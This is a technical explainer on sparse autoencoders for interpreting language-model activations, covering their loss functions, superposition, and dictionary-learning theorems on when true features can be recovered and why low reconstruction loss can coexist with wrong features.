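# What the sparse autoencoder training objective rewards when dictionary-recovery guarantees fail

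## What is a sparse autoencoder trained to do?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, which are the numbers the larger network produces at some layer. It converts these activations into a long list in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs them from the nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one concept the larger network uses, so that a person can read off what the network represents on a given input. The method adapts sparse dictionary learning, an older technique from signal processing, to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied it to small language models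 within weeks of each other. Less than a year later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reported a sparse autoencoder with 16 million hidden units, trained on GPT-4.

### Features as directions, and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Often none of the vector's coordinates, called neurons, tracks a single concept. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

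The usual alternative is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. On this view, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail, every feature has a fixed direction, and an activation is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input:

x = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

Here x is the activation, gⱼ is the direction of true feature j, and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero or positive. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways; only the final sum is linear. Part of the support for this linear picture comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features are exceptions, with a more complicated geometry than a single direction.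 There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any, but they do think that "cat" and "car" are features in a sense that "cat plus car", a mixture of the two, is not. This distinction can't be drawn from vector arithmetic alone, since all three are directions.

A network may represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of n dimensions holds at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must then overlap. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a feature in superposition is useful only so far as its value can be read back despite the overlap. In high dimensions the overlaps can be slight, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Sparsity makes the overlaps tolerable, because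 features that are rarely present rarely interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a toy network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

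*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses three colours in two dimensions, an example small enough to work by hand. Let red, green and blue be the unit vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. An input with only red, at strength 2, gives the activation (2, 0). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 2 for red and −1 for each of the others. Setting negative values to zero leaves the correct answer, with red at 2 and the others at 0.

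Now suppose red and green are both present at strength 1, giving the activation (0.5, 0.87). Its two coordinates don't determine the strengths of all three colours. Because the three directions sum to zero, red 2, green 2 and blue 1 give the same activation as red 1 and green 1. Sparsity helps undo superposition here by favouring red 1 and green 1, which uses fewer colours. But (0.5, 0.87) also has length one, so a dictionary with a "yellow" direction pointing that way could account for the activation with one component, which is sparser still.

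### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An autoencoder for activations of n dimensions has m hidden units, or latents, and m is usually much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues worked with a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In the standard version two equations describe the whole network:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a constant b from the activation, uses the matrix E and the offset c to turn the result into one number per latent, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output z holds the strengths of the latents. The second equation is the decoder. It multiplies each latent's strength by that latent's column of D, then adds these products and b to produce the reconstruction x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ. The columns of D, d₁ to dₘ, are the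 dictionary. This form deliberately copies the sum of true features above.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c by gradient descent so as to lower the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations (eight billion of them, for Bricken and colleagues):

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with every column of D held at length one.

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error of the reconstruction. The L1 norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' strengths, and λ sets how much that sum counts relative to the error. Some papers average the squared error over coordinates and others add it up, so values of λ from different papers are not comparable.

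The constraint on the columns prevents training from reducing the penalty simply by lengthening them. For the input with red at strength 2, a latent whose column is (1, 0) gives an exact reconstruction with a penalty of 2λ. If the column could grow to (2, 0), strength 1 would give the same reconstruction with a penalty of λ, and a column of (200, 0) would reduce the penalty to λ/100. Longer columns could therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without making the code any sparser. Cunningham and colleagues give this reason for normalising their dictionary.

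The loss penalises the sum of the strengths, the L1 norm, because it gives gradient descent a useful gradient. The count of nonzero latents, L0, measures sparsity directly, but a small change in a nonzero strength leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is no help in training. The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too low, an effect known as shrinkage, even when the dictionary is right. Suppose a latent with strength z points exactly along a true feature that is present alone at strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2 if a exceeds λ/2.

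The encoder is also a compromise. Finding the sparsest code for an activation under a given dictionary is NP-hard, so the encoder approximates it with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues chose this partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that stronger methods might extract features from the activations that the network itself cannot read. They let the encoder directions differ from the decoder directions, whereas Cunningham and colleagues force the two to be the same. In the autoencoders that Bricken and colleagues trained, latents for similar features have nearly the same decoder direction, but their encoder directions tilt away from each other, which reduces false activation.

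Two numbers summarise how well an autoencoder meets its training objective. One is L0, averaged over inputs. The other is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the autoencoder's mean squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Gao and colleagues report the ratio itself as normalised error, so a normalised error of 0.2 means an explained variance of 80%. Neither number means much alone, because an autoencoder can reconstruct almost any activation if it has as many active latents as the layer has dimensions, and it can be perfectly sparse if it has none.

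### Other ways of enforcing sparsity

Most later designs keep the decoder and the squared error but change how they limit the number of active latents. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) write these designs in one notation by observing that the encoder's last step always either passes each latent's value on unchanged or sets it to zero. The designs differ in which latents they set to zero.

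TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues took up from earlier work, keep the k largest latents on every input and zero the others. They have no L1 penalty, so no penalty shrinks the latents, and L0 is k. Column length still matters because the autoencoder selects latents by the size of z, and a latent could offset a small z with a long column. For that reason, *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of TopK autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, resets the columns to length one after each training step.

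BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. It keeps the largest latent activations across the batch, an average of k per input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that the resulting autoencoder activates a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. *Priors in Time* (2025) formulates BatchTopK training as minimising squared error subject to a fixed mean L0.

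JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The loss penalizes L0 directly, and training uses an approximate gradient because L0 has no usable one. According to Bussmann and colleagues, the drawback is that sparsity can't be set in advance, so reaching a given L0 takes a compute-intensive search over penalty weights.

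Matryoshka autoencoders add reconstruction terms to the loss. Tang and colleagues add a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors at several values of k. Another version nests dictionaries by width, so that, for example, the first few hundred latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest.

### From a low loss to a claim about features

None of these losses contains the true features gⱼ, because nobody knows them. Any claim about the network based on a trained autoencoder is therefore an inference, which Cunningham and colleagues state explicitly. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, then finding directions that can sparsely reconstruct every activation may recover the network's features. They add that both theory and experiments with synthetic data show that an L1 penalty can achieve this.

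The argument assumes that only one set of directions, up to order and scale, can rebuild every activation sparsely. Dictionary learning theorems prove this under certain conditions on sparsity, independence and geometry, but nobody has verified those conditions for language models. Without uniqueness, a low loss shows that the autoencoder has found a sparse description of the activations, but does not show that the network uses the same directions.

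Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could place its latents so densely that every activation had its own. Reconstruction would be perfect and sparsity maximal, but the dictionary would have no structure. They therefore treat the loss as a poor guide to quality, and also test whether latents match known concepts, have simple explanations and affect only a few of the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number for judging whether an autoencoder was working, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, while recovering the underlying structure is "a separate endpoint".

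Without a recovery guarantee, researchers often argue that latents with clear meanings are unlikely to be artefacts. Interpretability is some evidence for this, but weaker than it seems. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with random weights, its latents had a higher median automated interpretability score than those from the trained transformer, largely because so many of them each responded to one particular token. Human raters did favour the trained model's latents. Still, a latent can be easy to interpret because it reflects a regularity in the text, even if the network has learned nothing about that regularity. Effects on the model's output are a better check, since the autoencoder isn't trained on them.

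### Three sources of failure

A sparse autoencoder can learn the wrong latents and still reach a fairly low loss. This can happen for different reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The data may not determine the features. If red and green always occurred together and in equal amounts, every activation containing them would lie on the ray through (0.5, 0.87). Infinitely many pairs of directions on either side of that ray add up to it, and red and green are only one of them. No change to the loss or the training procedure could identify red and green from these activations alone. That would require other inputs or further assumptions.

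The objective may also be lower for features other than the true ones. Suppose that red and green each occur alone on some inputs and together, at independently varying strengths, on others. The activations then fill the wedge between the two directions, and many lie exactly on its edges, so the directions of red and green can be read from the edges. Even so, the true features rebuild an input with red at 2 and green at 1 at a penalty of 3λ, while a dictionary with a spare latent for yellow rebuilds the same activation from yellow at 1 and red at 1, at a penalty of 2λ. If the encoder can find those strengths, the loss is lower with yellow, and the red latent then understates how much red is present. A well-known failure of this kind is absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stays off because a more specific latent carries that feature.

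Finally, training may stop short of the lowest loss, because the loss is not convex and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best solution. Tang and colleagues construct a case with two perpendicular features and two latents, where one latent responds to both features and outputs their average while the other never activates. The gradient is zero there, even though the error is 1 and another solution has error 0. Dead latents, which never activate, are also common in practice. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents went dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder, which used them. A better training procedure is the right response to these failures, but it would make matters worse for red and green in the wedge, because the solution with the yellow latent has the lower loss.

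## When is recovery of a sparse dictionary guaranteed, and which conditions fail here?

Dictionary learning has theorems for each way an autoencoder can miss the true features. Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which the data determine the features. Local-minimum theorems give conditions under which an L1 objective is lower at the true dictionary than at any nearby one. Algorithmic theorems give conditions under which a specified procedure finds the true dictionary in a practical amount of time. All of them assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and they add conditions on how many features are active at once, how much the directions overlap and which features occur together.

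### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Suppose the dictionary is known and only the strengths of the latents are unknown. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that an activation then has at most one code whose number of active latents is less than half the dictionary's spark. The spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with at most s active latents each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would show that some set of at most 2s columns is linearly dependent, which is impossible when 2s is smaller than the spark.

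Computing the spark is NP-hard, but the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two columns, gives a lower bound on it. Take any r columns of length one and write their inner products in a matrix. The diagonal entries are 1 and the others lie between −μ and μ. By Gershgorin's theorem, every eigenvalue of this matrix is at least 1 − (r − 1)μ, and the columns are independent if that number is positive. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the code is unique whenever

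s < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Under the same condition, the exact code with the smallest L1 norm is also the sparsest, which is a classical reason for penalising the L1 norm instead of the number of nonzero entries. For red, green and blue, μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only inputs with a single colour.

A dictionary with more columns than dimensions can't have arbitrarily low coherence. According to the Welch bound, m directions in n dimensions satisfy

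μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

For 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound gives μ of at least 0.035. The bound on s is then at most 14.7, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features. Adding more directions changes little, because the Welch bound levels off at 1/√768, or 0.036. These figures assume ideal spacing. If the 16,000 directions are drawn at random, the closest pair has an absolute cosine of about 0.2, and the guarantee covers only two active features.

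Autoencoders in use activate more latents than the guarantee covers. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations of the language model Pythia-160M, with 40 latents active per input. For a dictionary of that size, the guarantee covers at most 15 active latents. Covering 40 would require a coherence below 1/79, which 4,096 directions could reach only in about 2,500 dimensions or more.

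The coherence bound is a sufficient condition, though, so a code that exceeds it may still be unique. In a dictionary of random directions in 768 dimensions, any 768 directions are linearly independent with probability one, so the spark is 769. Exact codes with up to 384 active features are therefore unique, while the coherence bound for the same dictionary guarantees uniqueness only up to two.

The figure of 384 is too high in practice, because different codes can produce activations that are distinct but almost equal. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives an estimate in between. Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) cites its standard condition, n ≥ Cs log(m/s) for some constant C, under which many random dictionaries allow accurate recovery. With s = 40 active latents out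 of m = 4,096, s log(m/s) is about 185, so whether n = 768 dimensions are enough depends on C and on how closely a learned dictionary resembles a random one.

### Unique dictionaries

An autoencoder must find the dictionary as well as the codes. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein gave conditions in 2006 under which only one dictionary fits the data, and Hillar and Sommer later weakened those conditions. One version of their theorem applies when the m true directions satisfy the spark condition, meaning that no two different codes with at most s active features give the same activation. It also requires, for every possible set of s features, s + 1 inputs on which those features are active with random strengths. Then, with probability one, any m-column dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly, using at most s columns for each, is the same as the true dictionary except for the order and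 scale of its columns.

The proof is short for s = 1. Each true feature appears alone on some input, and a single column must reconstruct that activation, so the column points along the feature. Two features can't share a column, because their directions would then be parallel. With m features and m columns, each column therefore matches exactly one feature.

For s = 2, the inputs containing features 1 and 2 fill out a plane, and with enough of them, two learned columns must span the same plane. The inputs containing features 1 and 3 determine another plane. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1.

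By this result, any training method that reconstructs the data exactly at the right sparsity and width has found the true features, whatever loss it used. The earlier theorem also required the competing dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and restricted its codes, but Hillar and Sommer dropped both requirements.

The theorem requires s + 1 inputs from every set of s features, which comes to about 10⁹⁸ inputs for 40 active features out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues trained on 512 million tokens. No corpus could supply all the missing combinations of features, because many of them would make no sense as text. Far fewer inputs may be enough, but this theorem doesn't prove that.

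### The true dictionary as a local minimum

Local-minimum theorems need far less data because they prove only that small changes to the true dictionary raise the objective. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied a square dictionary, with n features in n dimensions. They minimized the summed L1 norm of the codes, subject to exact reconstruction and dictionary columns of length one. Each feature is independently active with probability p, and its strength when active follows a standard Gaussian, so it may be negative.

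Let μ₂ be the overlap of a column with all the others together, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared cosines with them, for the column where this is largest. Gribonval and Schnass prove that with N inputs the true dictionary is very probably a local minimum if

μ₂ < 1 − p − √(πn/(2N)),

once N exceeds a constant times n log n. For 768 dimensions, n log n is about 5,100.

Two features in two dimensions show where 1 − p comes from. If their directions have cosine μ and the first dictionary column tilts slightly towards the second direction, by an amount t, the code must change from (a₁, a₂) to roughly (a₁(1 + tμ), a₂ − ta₁) to rebuild the same activation. On inputs without feature 2, the second entry was zero and now adds |t||a₁| to the L1 norm. On inputs with feature 2, the signs are random, so the change in that entry raises the norm as often as it lowers it and averages to zero.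 Only the inputs without feature 2 therefore penalize tilts in both directions. The average change in the norm is |t|(1 − p) + tμ, multiplied by the average of |a₁|, which is positive for tilts in either direction exactly when μ < 1 − p.

If the true dictionary is a local minimum, descent from a good enough starting point will arrive at it, but other minima may exist, and some may be lower. Gribonval and Schnass looked for others in a two-dimensional example with 1,000 inputs, μ = 0.05 and p = 0.7. They found only the true dictionary and the same dictionary with its columns exchanged. They hoped to prove the same result in higher dimensions but had not done so.

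Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local Identifiability of l₁-minimization Dictionary Learning*, found the exact boundary for square dictionaries, apart from the borderline case itself. When exactly s features are active and every pair of directions has the same cosine μ, the true dictionary is a local minimum if

√s · |μ| < 1 − (s − 1)/(n − 1),

and is not one if the inequality is reversed. For 40 active features in 768 dimensions, this allows cosines up to 0.15. The condition of Gribonval and Schnass allows about 0.034, and the coherence bound for known dictionaries would require less than 0.013. In general, Wu and Yu's result permits a number of active features of order 1/μ², where the older coherence results stop at order 1/μ. They conjecture that the same order holds for dictionaries wider than the activation space.

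This condition is almost necessary. Beyond its boundary, a nearby dictionary has a lower objective value than the true one, so no algorithm can both minimise the objective and return the true dictionary, as Wu and Yu point out. Violating the coherence bound does not have this consequence. Wu and Yu's conclusion applies only to their setting, which has a square dictionary, exact reconstruction and strengths of either sign.

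*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) analyses squared error plus an L1 penalty, the closest classical match to the autoencoder loss. Its theorem allows for noise and for dictionaries with more features than the activation space has dimensions. It assumes that every set of s features is equally likely to be active, that the active strengths are bounded and stay away from zero, and that their signs are symmetric and uncorrelated. The absolute cosines between any dictionary column and any s others must also sum to at most 1/4. Under these conditions, if the L1 weight λ and the noise are small enough, the average loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary. Without noise, this minimum converges to the true dictionary as λ goes to zero.

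If 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions could reach the Welch bound, the limit of 1/4 would allow seven active features. But the theorem has another condition, which combines sparsity, overlap and the variation in strengths. It requires a ratio that is never more than 1 to exceed a quantity that, for a dictionary of this shape, is at least 16 times s. No distribution of strengths could satisfy it, even with one feature active. Gribonval and colleagues suspect that the limit on width is an artefact of using coherence in the proof. The failed condition is therefore better evidence about the proof technique than about whether the loss has a minimum near the true features.

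### Algorithms that find the dictionary

A local minimum is of little use if we don't know where to start searching for it, and algorithmic theorems address this problem. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) recovered square dictionaries exactly by solving a series of convex problems. Their randomised method works with roughly n² log² n noiseless inputs when the number of active features is of order √n, according to a comparison by Gribonval and colleagues.

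Arora and colleagues (2014) used clustering to recover wider dictionaries to a chosen accuracy, and their method tolerates noise. The number of active features can be on the order of the smaller of 1/(μ log n) and m^(2/5), if feature strengths stay within fixed limits. Their model also permits mild dependence between features. In 2015, Arora and colleagues gave guarantees for alternating minimisation, which updates the codes and the dictionary in turn.

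These bounds all leave out constants, so they don't give a definite limit for 768 dimensions. None of them covers gradient descent on a one-layer encoder and a decoder. Recovery theorems for autoencoders exist, but they too make specific assumptions about the data (Dorrell, 2026, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*).

Where no theorem applies, experiments with known features can show how well recovery works without a guarantee. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a synthetic test with 128 true features that counts a feature as recovered when a latent matches it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 active latents, but only 23.4% with k = 50. Recovery can evidently depend heavily on k, although these percentages don't carry over to a language model.

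### Which features occur together

Most of the theorems assume that features occur independently or that all combinations are equally likely. Language almost certainly meets neither condition. Dorrell gives the example of base64, a way of writing data as text. A small autoencoder learned one latent for base64, and a larger one learned separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. If a network has a feature for base64 and another for digits in base64, the second occurs only when the first does. Such features are nested, with base64 as the parent and digits in base64 as the child.

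Some results use weaker assumptions, but nested features violate those as well. Hillar and Sommer don't require independence, but they require every set of s features to occur. Nelson and colleagues prove a theorem about agreement between autoencoders under weaker conditions. Every feature must have some chance of being the only one that two inputs share, and any two features must be able to appear on inputs that have no feature in common. A child feature can't meet the first condition, because two inputs that share the child also share its parent.

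Correlation by itself is less of a problem. Dorrell derived a condition that every optimum of the L1 objective with nonnegative codes must satisfy. Features satisfy it, whatever the angles between them, if the others still take their full range of values across the inputs where any one feature is absent. Two strongly correlated features can meet this requirement if a few inputs contain each at full strength without the other. Satisfying this necessary condition doesn't guarantee recovery, but the condition suggests that the range of combinations in the data matters more than how often each one occurs.

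### Overlap between directions

Nobody can measure the coherence of a language model's true features, because nobody knows what they are. The features are known in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, and the classical assumption fails there. The network stored pairs of features in opposite directions, which have an absolute cosine of 1, the maximum, so the coherence bound guarantees nothing. At higher sparsity it arranged features in a pentagon, where the largest absolute cosine is 0.81, low enough for the bound to cover inputs with one active feature.

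But two features that point in opposite directions do the network little harm when only one of them is present. Feature strengths are positive, so the direction of the activation shows which feature is present. Coherence doesn't capture this because it uses the absolute value of the cosine.

### Signed strengths

The theorems also depend on the signs of the strengths. Gribonval and Schnass use Gaussian strengths, and Gribonval and colleagues require the signs of any two active features to be uncorrelated, with their product averaging zero. In a standard autoencoder every active strength is positive, so the product is always one. Nonnegative features, as in the model of activations used here, therefore violate the assumption. Subtracting the average activation doesn't restore it, because measuring each strength from its average would give absent features nonzero values, and the codes would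 no longer be sparse.

Losing this assumption can make recovery easier. The activation with red and green at strength 1 equals blue at strength −1, so if codes can be signed, the sparsest one uses blue alone. Requiring nonnegative codes rules this out. Every nonzero activation in the plane then lies either on one of the three colour directions or in exactly one wedge between two of them, so it has a unique code with at most two colours, although the coherence bound covers only codes with one colour.

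The tilting argument also changes if strengths and codes are nonnegative. Tilting the first column towards the second direction then makes it impossible to rebuild an input that contains only feature 1, and tilting it away adds |t|(1 − μ)a₁ to the L1 norm. As long as each feature sometimes occurs alone, the true dictionary is a local minimum for every μ below 1, whatever the value of p. This is consistent with Dorrell's condition, which allows two independent sparse features at any angle. Hillar and Sommer's theorem also still holds, because its random strengths lie between 0 and 1.

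### Width, exact sparsity and the shape of features

The uniqueness theorem compares the true dictionary only with others of the same width, but nobody knows the correct width for network activations. One extra column is enough to make the guarantee fail. With three colours and three columns, the yellow direction would have to replace a colour, and a single column could no longer represent inputs with only that colour. With a fourth column, yellow can be added without replacing anything, and some inputs need fewer active columns than under the true dictionary.

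Exact sparsity is just as doubtful. Gribonval and Schnass note that if strengths follow a Laplacian distribution, where values cluster near zero but are almost never exactly zero, the minimum may be close to the true dictionary but not equal to it, however many inputs there are. The guarantee from Gribonval and colleagues allows for noise, but only if the noise is roughly smaller than the weakest active feature.

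Autoencoders leave a larger error than that. Nelson and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.166 for a standard TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M activations scaled to length one, so the unexplained part has a typical length of about 0.41. If the 40 active latents were perpendicular and equally strong, each would contribute a length of about 0.14. The unexplained part is nearly three times that long, and may contain noise, weak features or structure that a sparse sum doesn't describe.

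Finally, all the theorems assume that a feature is a single direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues list several methods that instead model features as subspaces or curved surfaces. With such features, the best dictionary may not be unique. Suppose one feature's values are spread evenly around a circle. A dictionary could cover the circle with twelve evenly spaced latents, each responding to nearby points. Rotating all twelve by ten degrees gives a different dictionary with the same loss, so more data would not help choose between them. Researchers do not yet know how common such features are in language models.

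### Obstacles in trained autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues study the learned dictionary, which can be inspected directly. They call an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. Identifiability is weaker than recovery as defined here, since two runs could learn the same wrong features. But recovery requires it, because if two runs learn different features, at least one of them is wrong.

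Nelson and colleagues found that two TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M disagreed even though they differed only in their random seed. After the latents were paired up, the matched directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.81. The codes agreed less well, since only about 40% of the latents active in at least one code for an input were active in both. Nelson and colleagues name three obstacles that may explain such instability: bidirectional features, the conditioning of the dictionary and the expressiveness of the encoder.

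Because a standard sparse autoencoder's latents are nonnegative, it needs two latents with opposite directions to represent a feature that can be positive or negative. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found many such pairs in trained autoencoders. The pairs use up capacity and push the coherence close to 1, so the classical recovery theorems don't apply. But an opposite pair may also represent two separate features that the network stores in opposite directions, as in the toy model, in which case two latents are correct.

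The synthetic evidence for this obstacle is also weaker than it looks. Nelson and colleagues generated data from 4,096 directions with strengths of either sign, then trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 nonnegative latents. A complete dictionary would have needed 8,192 latents, one for each sign of each direction. The matched directions of two runs had an average cosine of only 0.61, but autoencoders too narrow for their data were unlikely to do well.

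A sparse code is stable if the dictionary columns of its active latents are well conditioned. This means the columns are close to perpendicular, so the eigenvalues of their matrix of inner products are all close to 1. Nelson and colleagues measured the eigenvalues' average squared deviation from 1 over the 80 latents with the largest values before sparsification, and found 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.10 on synthetic data with randomly drawn directions. The Pythia-160M latents therefore overlap more than random directions would, which weakens the analogy with compressed sensing.

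Poor conditioning can make the codes ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs within the same error tolerance but activates different latents on a nonzero share of inputs. The red, green and yellow latents give a simple example of this ambiguity, since red 1 and green 1 together produce the same activation as yellow 1. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that autoencoders learn them. Still, it means that agreement between two dictionaries isn't enough to show that their latents will be active on the same inputs.

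The encoder is the remaining obstacle. The classical L1 theorems assume that each activation gets the best code available under the dictionary, but a standard one-layer encoder only approximates that code. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Gregor and LeCun (2010) in which encoders this simple fell short of the best code even with a fixed dictionary. An autoencoder could therefore have every true direction in its decoder and still assign them the wrong strengths.

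## Why can the loss be low when the features are wrong?

The L1 penalty produces wrong feature strengths even with the right dictionary and the best possible encoder. When a feature is present alone, the penalty reduces its strength by λ/2, and a feature weaker than λ/2 disappears from the code. Longer training can't correct this shrinkage, because the reduced strengths minimize the loss.

When several features are active, the shortfall also depends on how their directions overlap. If the directions of two active features have cosine c, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives each latent a shortfall of λ/(2(1 + c)), as long as both latent strengths stay positive. The shortfall is λ/2 for perpendicular features and λ for red and green, whose cosine is −0.5. With λ = 0.2, the red latent has strength 0.9 when red is present alone at strength 1, and 0.8 when green is also present at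 strength 1.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured shrinkage in autoencoders trained on a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues. Bal kept the set of active latents fixed on each input and refitted only their strengths to the activation. This raised the strengths by 22.5% in an L1 autoencoder, but changed them by only 0.05% in a TopK autoencoder with about the same number of active latents. Because the set of active latents stays fixed, refitting can correct shrinkage but can't restore a feature that the penalty has removed from the code.

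### Perfect reconstruction from the wrong directions

Wrong directions are harder to repair than low strengths, and an autoencoder can learn them and still reach a loss of zero. Without a sparsity penalty, a ReLU autoencoder can rebuild every activation exactly by using two latents per coordinate, one pointing each way, because any number u equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). In 768 dimensions this takes 1,536 latents, and any other set of perpendicular axes would work equally well, whatever the true features are. The code isn't sparse, since about 768 latents are active on each input, but only a penalty or a limit on active latents can rule it out.

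The limit also has to be tight enough. Bal's toy network stored 22 features in eight dimensions, with about one active per input on average. Bal trained three autoencoders on its activations at each setting, each with 128 latents, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 with it.

| Autoencoder | Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
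|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

In both designs, the settings with higher error recovered more features. The autoencoder with the lowest error recovered 11% of them, about as many as 128 random directions in eight dimensions would. This is expected, because a limit of 13 active latents in eight dimensions barely constrains where the latents point.

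*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a construction showing that error can be misleading even when k is fixed, which the table can't show because its autoencoders differ in sparsity. Suppose all activations are multiples of a single direction v. Two latents tilted from v by an angle θ, on opposite sides, can rebuild an activation of strength a if each has strength a/(2 cos θ), because their components perpendicular to v cancel. A second pair handles negative multiples of v. With k = 2, the error is zero for every θ below 90 degrees.

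At 80 degrees, each latent has a cosine of only 0.17 with v. A second autoencoder could tilt its latents in another perpendicular direction and also have zero error, yet the absolute cosine between any latent in one dictionary and any latent in the other would be at most about 0.03. Removing latents to see what they do would not expose the problem, because each latent would look very important on its own. Removing one of the pair gives a squared error of a²/(4 cos² θ), or 8.3a² at 80 degrees, while removing both gives only a².

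An L1 penalty would distinguish these dictionaries from the true one, because their summed strengths are a/cos θ. At 80 degrees, that is 5.8 times the sum for a single latent along v. Setting k = 1 would also distinguish them, since one latent can rebuild the activation only by pointing along it. In practice, the effect of an L1 penalty can be weak. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes ReLU autoencoders trained with this penalty on data with 256 known features. Their reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, but the penalty then turned the latents towards the true features only slowly and incompletely.

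### Features that cancel

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse when an autoencoder recovers the strengths as well as the directions. They simplify the network by leaving out the offsets and the L1 penalty and by using one matrix W for both encoder and decoder:

z = ReLU(Wx), x̂ = Wᵀz

The activation is x = Ga, where the columns of G are the true directions and a is the list of strengths. The features are independent, and each is absent with probability S.

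Their positive result applies in the limit as S approaches 1, where almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. If no two true directions have a positive cosine, then W = Gᵀ gives zero loss and the correct strengths. When an input contains only feature j, at strength aⱼ, latent j computes aⱼ. Every other latent computes aⱼ times a cosine that is zero or negative, and the ReLU sets the product to zero.

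The condition that no two features have a positive cosine is severe. A space of n dimensions can hold at most 2n such directions, so 768 dimensions allow at most 1,536 features. The synthetic test by Cui and colleagues used 200 features in 20 dimensions, five times the maximum, so it didn't test the theorem. In that test, the average number of true features that activated the same latent fell as S increased, which fits the general idea that sparsity helps. A TopK encoder with k = 1 wouldn't need this condition for inputs with a single feature, because the correct latent always has the largest value.

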